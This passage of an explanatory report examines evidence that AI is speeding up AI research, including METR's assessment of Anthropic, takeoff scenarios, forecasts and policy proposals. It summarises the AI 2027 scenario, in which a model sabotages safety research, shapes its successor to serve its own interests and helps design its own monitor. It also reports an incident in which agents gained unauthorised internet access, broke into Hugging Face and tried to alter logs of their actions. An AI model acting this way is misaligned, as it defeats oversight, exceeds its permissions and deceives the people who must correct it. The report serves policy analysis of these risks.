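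A month later the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term broadly. His remark doesn't strictly conflict with the October finding, because AI help could be what keeps the index rising at its old rate if ideas keep getting harder to find. But an interview comment without a number is weaker evidence than the measured trend, which showed no acceleration at Google DeepMind.

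### An outside look at Anthropic

The most thorough investigation so far took place at Anthropic. METR worked there for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but could not try the models themselves.

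METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They held this view loosely and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

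The public part of the case is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models or statistical method. The index has no natural unit, so using it requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. If the hardest tasks lie far apart on the scale, a model that begins to solve them gains many points, and recent progress looks fast. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR got results ranging from 1.1, which would be barely any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

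The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The case for a lasting speedup depends heavily on models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an unchanged rate of progress otherwise. Newer internal models make a lasting change look more likely. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. That is also the relevant date for the feedback loop, since a model can start helping with its successor long before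 customers see it.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Faster progress could have many causes, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so people never ran some experiments, and that AI now lets them test far more ideas. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the gain was due to AI.

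METR itself guesses that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and without AI the company would make 1.2 units of progress a year. AI would therefore be multiplying its pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2).

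A change in training methods, rather than AI tools, may explain at least part of the rise. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as earlier kinds. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before companies had released any reasoning models, so it averages a slower period with a faster one. That would make the later rise look bigger even if AI tools had contributed nothing.

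Readers cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR quotes its explanation that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check.

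The redacted evidence was mixed. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and the evaluators were uncertain how to combine it, so it seems wrong to treat it as proof that Anthropic is withholding. METR's judgement still deserves more weight than the public index alone would justify, because its evaluators had seen far more than anyone else outside Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known analyst of the subject, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

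The assessment mostly describes AI helping people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic withheld the details of this finding, among others.

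### Anthropic's threshold

A doubling of the rate of progress can trigger the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to safeguards as its models improve. In the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI and not to more compute or other inputs.

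The company has described itself as steadily closer to this threshold. In April it said the effect of AI was "well short of" a doubling. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that research was significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. By November it was warning prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

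METR had read the private version of the August report, which expressed less certainty than the public one. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x. "Not yet twice as fast" was literally true of that number, but "about twice as fast" would have been more informative to the public.

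METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, and found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, goes further and argues that Anthropic has now crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line. On a natural reading of the two conditions she may well be right, but the case is less clear than the headline figure makes it look. METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average that included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic, while the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. And if AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, its contribution is a factor of about 1.7. Whether that is enough depends on whether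 AI must account for all of the doubling or only most of it.

### From a doubling of progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra also argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for the researchers. Her calculation starts with effective compute. AI speeds up the gains from better algorithms, while chips arrive at the same rate as before.

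If algorithms and chips each used to contribute half a unit of progress a year, and chips still do, algorithms have to contribute one and a half units for total progress to double. That is three times their old rate. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and the share due to AI are uncertain.

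AI research requires compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula that weights the two equally, so output rises with the square root of labour if compute is fixed. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times the labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After some months at the higher speed, Anthropic needs even more labour to maintain it, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. She means that everyone at the company would think, read and type ten times as fast, which is worth far more than having ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way.

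The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table below applies the first two steps to several of METR's estimates, assuming that algorithms used to supply half of progress and that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. The last column weights labour at one-third instead of one-half, matching the share of research spending that Ho and Whitfill assign to people.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms due to AI | Labour gain, equal weights | Labour gain, one-third weight |
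|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| 2.9 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |

The first step relies on an unstated assumption that points on the index still track effective compute as they did before. If Anthropic has put more of its training into the kinds of task in the index, scores could rise twice as fast even if effective compute did not. The labour gain would then be smaller than the figure in any row.

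The choice of formula in the second step matters even more. The harmonic mean treats labour and compute as hard to substitute for each other, so adding labour alone always less than doubles research output. If AI labour has made algorithms improve more than twice as fast, either that formula is wrong for AI research or AI is also getting more out of each experiment, for instance by catching a faulty run early. In the second case, researchers would need less of a speed-up than Cotra calculates. Either way, METR's finding, if it holds, is evidence against the tightest version of the compute bottleneck.

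Cotra treats the growing difficulty of ideas as a modest correction, but it could be the largest step in the calculation. If algorithmic efficiency would normally triple every year and AI doubled the pace six months ago, efficiency is now about 1.7 times what it would have been. If research gets harder in proportion to efficiency, keeping up the doubled pace takes 1.7 times the research input, or three times the labour if labour has to supply all of it, so a fourfold gain becomes twelvefold. If research gets harder only with the square root of efficiency, the fourfold gain becomes about sevenfold.

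So ten is a reasonable answer to Cotra's question, with a wide margin on both sides, but more direct evidence suggests a lower number. Kwa put the gain from coding agents at about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. He also used a simpler rule, suggested by Greenblatt, in which overall research speed rises with labour to the power of 0.55. Doubling research speed then takes only about 3.5 times the labour, because the rule measures research speed directly and leaves out the first and last of Cotra's steps.

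Cotra finds support in informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But people voted by clicking emoji, METR considered the result very loose evidence, and the history of such estimates is a reason to discount it. Both the poll result and the estimate it supports are uncertain, so their agreement adds little evidence.

For a tenfold gain, AI would also have to greatly speed up reading, planning and interpreting results. If researchers spend half their time on code and AI doesn't help with the rest, Kwa's formula requires a hundredfold rise in code output, and Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the spring. AI does help with the other work, but tests of research judgement show little sign of gains that large. Either the measured doubling overstates the real change in Anthropic's research, or AI is helping in ways that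 counts of code don't capture. A gain of three to five times would fit most of the evidence fairly well. Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year needs more than this, because it assumes that the gain will keep compounding.

### Well-specified tasks at one company

METR's headline estimates all concern tasks with clear instructions and answers that someone can grade. AI improved first at this kind of work. A model that solves twice as many such tasks is more useful in a laboratory, but it may be no better at deciding which result deserves another month of work. Models are also solving more of the tasks in Anthropic's benchmarks, so the newest scores depend on a shrinking number of hard ones.

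The indexes may disagree partly because they use different mixes of tasks. Todd could not get a clear account of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's, but his best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives Epoch's at the top end. He pays more attention to Anthropic's for that reason, since a feedback loop would start with coding agents. The emphasis on coding would also make Anthropic's index a less reliable guide to general ability, because Anthropic has concentrated its efforts on coding.

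The study also covers only one company. Google DeepMind's steady index suggests that the effect is not universal, but DeepMind's models and ways of working differ from Anthropic's, and nobody has run both companies' data through the same analysis. The difference may just be that Anthropic has handed more work to agents. If so, other companies could see a similar rise once they do the same, and a flat trend in October would be weak evidence about the following year.

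Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI was speeding up its research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company invited METR in while preparing what could be the largest share offering ever, and a firm whose models help build better models is attractive to investors. But Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown during the same weeks, and admitting to a doubling would trigger the company's own policy. Its public estimate in August was more reassuring than its private one, the opposite of what we would expect if it were trying to impress investors.

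METR also has interests to declare. It depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

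## Scenarios of the transition

METR's assessment covers one company over a few months. Forecasting when machines will design their successors also requires a view of what happens next and in what order. Several writers have set out their views as scenarios. They disagree about what AI will automate first, when people will stop contributing, how much faster research will become and what could stop it from speeding up.

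The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional American company. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a more gradual take-off in his 2018 blog post *Takeoff speeds*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect an even slower one in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In 2026 Anthropic outlined three possible futures, and Chan and colleagues examined an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a five-level roadmap.

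| Scenario | What AI automates first | When people stop contributing | Speed-up | What could stop or slow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Coding | A few months after AI takes over coding | Algorithms improve 50 times as fast | A decision to slow down |
| Gradual take-off | Many tasks, each imperfectly at first | No particular moment | World output doubles in four years before it ever doubles in one | Not part of the argument |
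| Normal technology | Separate tasks, as organisations adopt the tools | They stay in control | Gradual, over decades | Slow adoption and real-world testing |
| Anthropic: gains compound | Coding and running experiments | They keep setting directions and judging results | 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more | Human review and other slow steps |
| Anthropic: the loop closes | The whole research process | When AI can also choose directions | As fast as compute allows | Lack of compute, or a joint pause |
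| Software explosion | Coding, then other research tasks | At full automation | Tenfold within about a year and a half | Diminishing returns, compute, slow steps, policy |
| Five-level roadmap | Upgrades that people have designed | Possibly never | No estimate | Slow or costly feedback, human vetoes |

Anthropic's remaining future, in which progress stalls, has no speed-up to compare.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

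In *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain builds a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, and concentrates on making them good at AI research. The scenario's multipliers compare the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress with what it would be without AI help.

| Date in the story | Best model in use | Multiplier | What OpenBrain's researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Most of the research |
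| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Manage teams of AI agents |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Choose directions, but no longer write code |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Very little |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Struggle to follow what is happening |

In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of its AI model Agent-3 by March 2027. Together they do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because the company still has to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish. About half of all progress comes from growth in computing power, which Agent-3 does not accelerate, so the overall pace only roughly doubles.

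The later rise from 4 to 50 depends mainly on the assumption that the AIs' research judgement improves. In January, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at choosing what to study. OpenBrain then sets thousands of copies of Agent-3 to work on research problems and rewards them for impressive results. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human.

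This training needs someone to judge which results are impressive, and that judgment is part of the skill the training is meant to teach. Real models have become excellent coders without improving much at this skill, and most still do little better than chance at predicting which research proposals experts prefer.

A multiplier of 50 also requires AI labour to replace experiments fairly easily. OpenBrain has about 3,000 employees. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million workers, or 5,000 times its staff. With compute fixed and labour and compute weighted equally, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives about 71 times the research output. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, the low end of Davidson's range, output rises only about 14-fold. Agent-4 might get round this limit by choosing experiments much better than people do, so the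 result again depends on its judgement.

In AI 2027, human researchers lose their role over a single summer. In June the best of them still contribute, but the AI systems often reply that they tested the same idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. In September the older models find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, after hearing that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests rather than to follow the company's rules.

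People are still formally in charge when this happens. They can read Agent-5's code but can't understand it, and Agent-5 helped design the system that monitors it. This version of Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* ends with the AI killing everyone. In the other ending, the government slows the research and spends more on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and power passes to those who own or control the AI.

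Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of their *AI 2027* scenario guesswork. Co-author Scott Alexander suggested in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, because most of the team expected events to move more slowly.

### How AI 2027 has fared

Kokotajlo and his co-authors concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace their scenario predicted, while most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule.

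AI 2027 predicted that AI would solve 85 per cent of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Growth in the length of coding tasks that models could complete 80 per cent of the time almost exactly matched a typical run of the forecasting model behind the scenario. It was only about two-thirds as fast as the curve the team had published, but that curve contained an error.

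The overall figure of 65 per cent is therefore quite uncertain. It averages over categories of prediction, whereas averaging over individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but almost half of those concern computing power, which is weak evidence of what models can do. AI's effect on research speed also lowered the average. One of the graders explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start of the story, not because the benefit had grown too slowly since.

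Since then, events have moved closer to the story. In the story, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If METR's central estimate for Anthropic is right, AI was already making it about 2.1 times as fast there in October. The steady trend at Google DeepMind, however, suggests that not every leading company is speeding up this way. The leading company in the story has annualised revenue of $55 billion in 2026, and Anthropic had passed $47 billion by May. In November the AI Futures Project announced that an explosion in 2027 looked likely after all.

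This is a good record for such a specific forecast, but weak evidence about the rest of the story. Events have matched the forecast so far mainly because AI got better at coding and companies spent heavily. From March 2027, the story depends on AI acquiring research judgement within months.

In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the graders estimated that the real gap between the leading American companies was two months at most. This error matters for the ending because a company that paused on its own could lose its lead almost at once.

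### Slower transitions

Christiano defines a gradual take-off as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now, so even a gradual take-off would bring the fastest growth in history.

He reasons that before anyone builds an AI that is very good at improving AI, people will build one that is mediocre at it. Companies will use the mediocre one because it is worth money, and each successor will be somewhat better. No project should therefore jump from insignificance to dominance. The argument depends on the assumption that AI ability improves without large jumps and that people exploit each improvement as it arrives.

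AI research has followed this pattern so far. AI tools gradually went from slowing programmers down to apparently helping them a great deal, and no single model accounted for the whole change. But the world economy shows no sign of 19 per cent growth. *AI 2027* also has a series of intermediate models, but it would almost certainly fail Christiano's test because the models follow one another too quickly for output to double first. People inside an AI company could experience a fairly smooth acceleration that looked sudden to everyone else.

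Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting them, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Factories took about forty years to get the main benefits of electricity, because they had to reorganise their buildings and their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, and a growing share of jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI.

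Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the slow steps outside the laboratory determine how much AI matters. This is convincing for hospitals and courts, but less so for AI companies, which can adopt a new tool within weeks. Anthropic handed most of its coding to Claude in little more than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research automatically speeds up progress in methods. They point out that the number of AI papers had been doubling in less than two years, with no clear sign that important new ideas were arriving faster, and that researchers tend to crowd into popular topics. AI agents have shown the same tendency in experiments.

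Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if they are wrong about the loop in which machines design their successors. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, expecting that even a self-improving AI would have to wait to find out what a drug does over decades of use, and could not hold an election before the constitution allows.

### Whether people keep a role in research

Anthropic's three scenarios differ mainly in how much research judgement machines can learn. If they can't learn it, progress may stall, as it could if chips or electricity ran short. Even then, the spread of existing models would still change a lot. For example, in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and the bottleneck shifted from finding them to repairing them.

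Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same upward curve. The weak results on judging research proposals are a reason to be less sure, since this future depends on that ability.

Anthropic thinks we are probably heading for a future in which AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge the results. Companies of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, a gain of 100 to 1,000 times per person. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's observation that the slowest step limits the whole process. If people keep 5 per cent of the work and do it no faster than before, research can speed up at most 20-fold. A 100-fold gain requires their share to fall to 1 per cent, and a 1,000-fold gain requires it to fall to 0.1 per cent, which would leave people directing the research only in the broadest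 terms.

When AI designs its own successors, it takes over those decisions too, and people mostly oversee and check what Anthropic calls a "virtual lab". Anthropic is least certain about what happens to alignment at this stage. Models might solve problems that people have not, or be wise enough to stop. But rare faults in today's models could grow more common and harder to understand as each model builds the next.

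Chan and colleagues, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, focus on what full automation could lead to. They argue that a much larger workforce could matter because progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. That is surely true, but it doesn't show that adding researchers would help as much as removing them would hurt. Under the harmonic-mean formula, adding them would help much less.

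Their tenfold acceleration assumes that the return to research stays at its estimated level, well above 1, while efficiency rises about 360-fold, and that no other bottleneck appears. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. They acknowledge that the evidence on compute is mixed and that there is no direct evidence on slow steps such as training runs.

A fast transition would be dangerous because defences often depend on physical work that AI can't accelerate as much as it accelerates threats. For example, AI might help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to each person. People who no longer do the research may also lose the skill to notice when it goes wrong.

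Chan and colleagues cite a recent incident to show that AI systems can already act outside their assigned roles. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI model host Hugging Face, and tried to alter the records of their actions. If agents behaved this way while doing AI research, they could influence the next model without anyone's approval.

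The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the Chinese roadmap, which ranks systems by how much of the improvement process they control. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. Levels 3 and 4 add control over what it learns next and how it adapts once in use, and at Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the researchers hope self-improvement could help with the rising cost of developing advanced models.

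They sorted 491 existing papers into these levels and placed 75.4 per cent at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9 per cent, about 29 papers, at Level 5. Self-editing systems such as Gödel Agent and Hyperagents seem to fit Level 5, but neither has started a long series of better models, so placement at Level 5 does not mean that the loop has closed. The researchers call sustained gains from one generation to the next an open problem.

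The roadmap relies on good feedback at every level, which is easier to get in coding than in robotics or medicine. A company could reach Level 5, the highest level, while people still set the objectives, protect the tests from tampering, grant resources and hold a veto over releases.

### Why people might let the loop close

The fast scenarios assume that companies will hand over the remaining decisions once machines can make them. In *AI 2027* this takes a committee vote, but it could also happen without anyone deciding it. At Anthropic, where human review has become a bottleneck, another copy of Claude already checks every proposed change. A review of this kind would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. Each step like this saves time and may well improve the product, so a company could give up most of its control through a series of sensible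 choices.

Company policies suggest that the handover isn't automatic. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's safety framework treats fully automated AI research as a critical risk. One sign of it would be sustained progress, with each new generation taking a fifth as long as it did in 2024. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development at that point until it has defined suitable safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold is fully automating the work of a team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic has a threshold for replacing its entire research staff, but admits that the threshold has been hard to apply.

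These commitments are a reason to doubt that companies would carry on as before. However, the companies wrote the rules and can change them, and each judges for itself when it has reached a threshold. A fivefold acceleration would also leave very little time to design new safeguards.

Competition is the main reason to expect restraint to fail. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that a company that stopped alone would only change which developer led, and that the new leader might be the least careful one. Other companies could reason the same way, and then all would continue even if each preferred that they all stop. The committee in *AI 2027* makes its choice under this kind of pressure.

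### Proposals to keep people in the loop

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make AI companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under the proposal, the government could also block risky training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies.

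A compulsory wait of two to three months would give each round a minimum length, which by Ord's theorem rules out a mathematical singularity. It would still allow four to six rounds a year. If each round doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow 16- to 64-fold every year. In *AI 2027*, the path from Agent-2 to Agent-5 takes ten months and includes three handovers from one model to the next, so the wait would add at most six to nine months.

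That might be enough to change the result if someone used the time well. METR's investigation of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would just fit into the longer wait. The law would also need to define "much stronger" carefully, because a company could otherwise build a series of models that were each only slightly better than the last. Chan and colleagues' suggestion to limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period would solve this problem.

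Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

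Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The weakness of perplexity as a measure is particularly serious for self-improvement, because a company could make a model much better at research through post-training and better tools while its ability to predict text hardly changed. The loop could then speed up without reaching the limit.

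The most direct proposal is to forbid building machines that design their successors. In September 2026 Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill would criminalise AI systems that people already use. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

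The effect of such a ban would depend heavily on its definition. If the definition covers any AI that helps to build better AI, the leading companies would already be violating the ban. If it covers only systems that build their successors with no human involvement, a company could comply by having one person approve each model, however little that person understood. A workable law would probably have to specify which decisions people must make and what information they must have. It would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and in November he said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI.

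None of these American rules would bind China. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, written by the team behind *AI 2027*, sets out a scenario that deals with this problem and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls joint regulation with China the plan's linchpin, because the American government can't control events while the race continues. In the plan, the two countries agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance. Rodriguez and Cox note that even this slowdown would be bewildering to live through, with the economy roughly doubling every year and only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

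Such an agreement would depend on verification. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. It adds that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build. *AI 2027* is more hopeful, noting that large data centres are hard to hide. But inspectors would also have to know what the chips were being used for, because the same data centre can serve customers one day and run AI systems that do research the next.

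The dispute about compute also affects how easily an explosion could be prevented. If progress needs ever larger experiments, an explosion is less likely and also easier to prevent, because a country would have trouble hiding a fast loop and limits on chips would slow it. If better software is enough, the loop could run on chips that a company already owns, and inspectors would have much less to look for.

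Restraint could matter as much to a forecast as any technical assumption. In *AI 2040*, an agreement between two governments delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

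## When it is expected to happen

The oldest predicted dates for a machine that outdoes its designers have passed, including the two I. J. Good gave, 1978 and the end of the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more careful, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he would have counted a large network or people closely linked to computers as well as a single machine. He was right that it wouldn't appear before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

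Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* predicts that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and sets the singularity at 2045. By 2045, he calculated, the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. On this timeline, machines that design their successors would arrive much closer to 2029 than to 2045. Several of the forecasts below are now earlier than Kurzweil's.

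Some more recent forecasts look too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain. She then estimated when someone could afford that much, and put the chance at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Six years later she was writing about superintelligence within a year. Forecasters have been both too early and too late, so the record doesn't justify adding twenty years to every new date.

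### Extending the time-horizon trend

Forecasters most often use the growth of METR's time horizon. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) lists the time horizons of leading models as about 30 seconds in 2022, four minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and six hours in 2025. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, newer data showed a doubling every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and every three months for those released in 2025 alone.

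Extending the trend takes only a starting point and a doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. From there, a month of full-time work (about 160 hours) is 3.7 doublings away, and a year (about 2,000 hours) is 7.4 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | April 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | mid-2028 |
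| 3 months | January 2027 | late 2027 |

The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR had few very long tasks, and it had to guess how long many of them would take people. With a four-month doubling time, this uncertainty alone means that AI could reach month-long tasks anywhere between July 2026 and October 2027.

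Cotra's own forecast soon looked too low. In January she expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be less than 15 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in April. Clark recounts that by then she thought a horizon of 100 hours by December was not unreasonable.

The trend could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons* attributed the faster growth largely to reinforcement learning, which at first used so little compute that companies could expand it very quickly. Once it takes a large share of total compute, it can't grow much faster than the total. The post forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Without one, it forecast that horizons would reach six months in early 2028 and that this would be enough to double the pace of research inside AI companies. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic had already doubled its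 pace by October 2026, when the four-month trend would have put the horizon at only about 50 hours. Either METR's estimate is too high or horizons much shorter than six months are enough to speed up research that much.

### Why month-long tasks are not full automation

A model with a one-month horizon fails at half of its month-long tasks. If a project required twelve such tasks to all succeed on the first try, the model would complete it about once in 4,000 attempts. An agent that notices its failures can try again, so its chances depend heavily on how easy the work is to check.

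Time horizons vary widely with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 models will have horizons of years to decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It forecasts horizons of hours or days for 90 per cent reliability on the same sort of task.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. One task asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical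 arguments. Designing good evaluations is normally part of building a new model, so the failure on the evaluation task is direct evidence of a skill machines would still have to learn.

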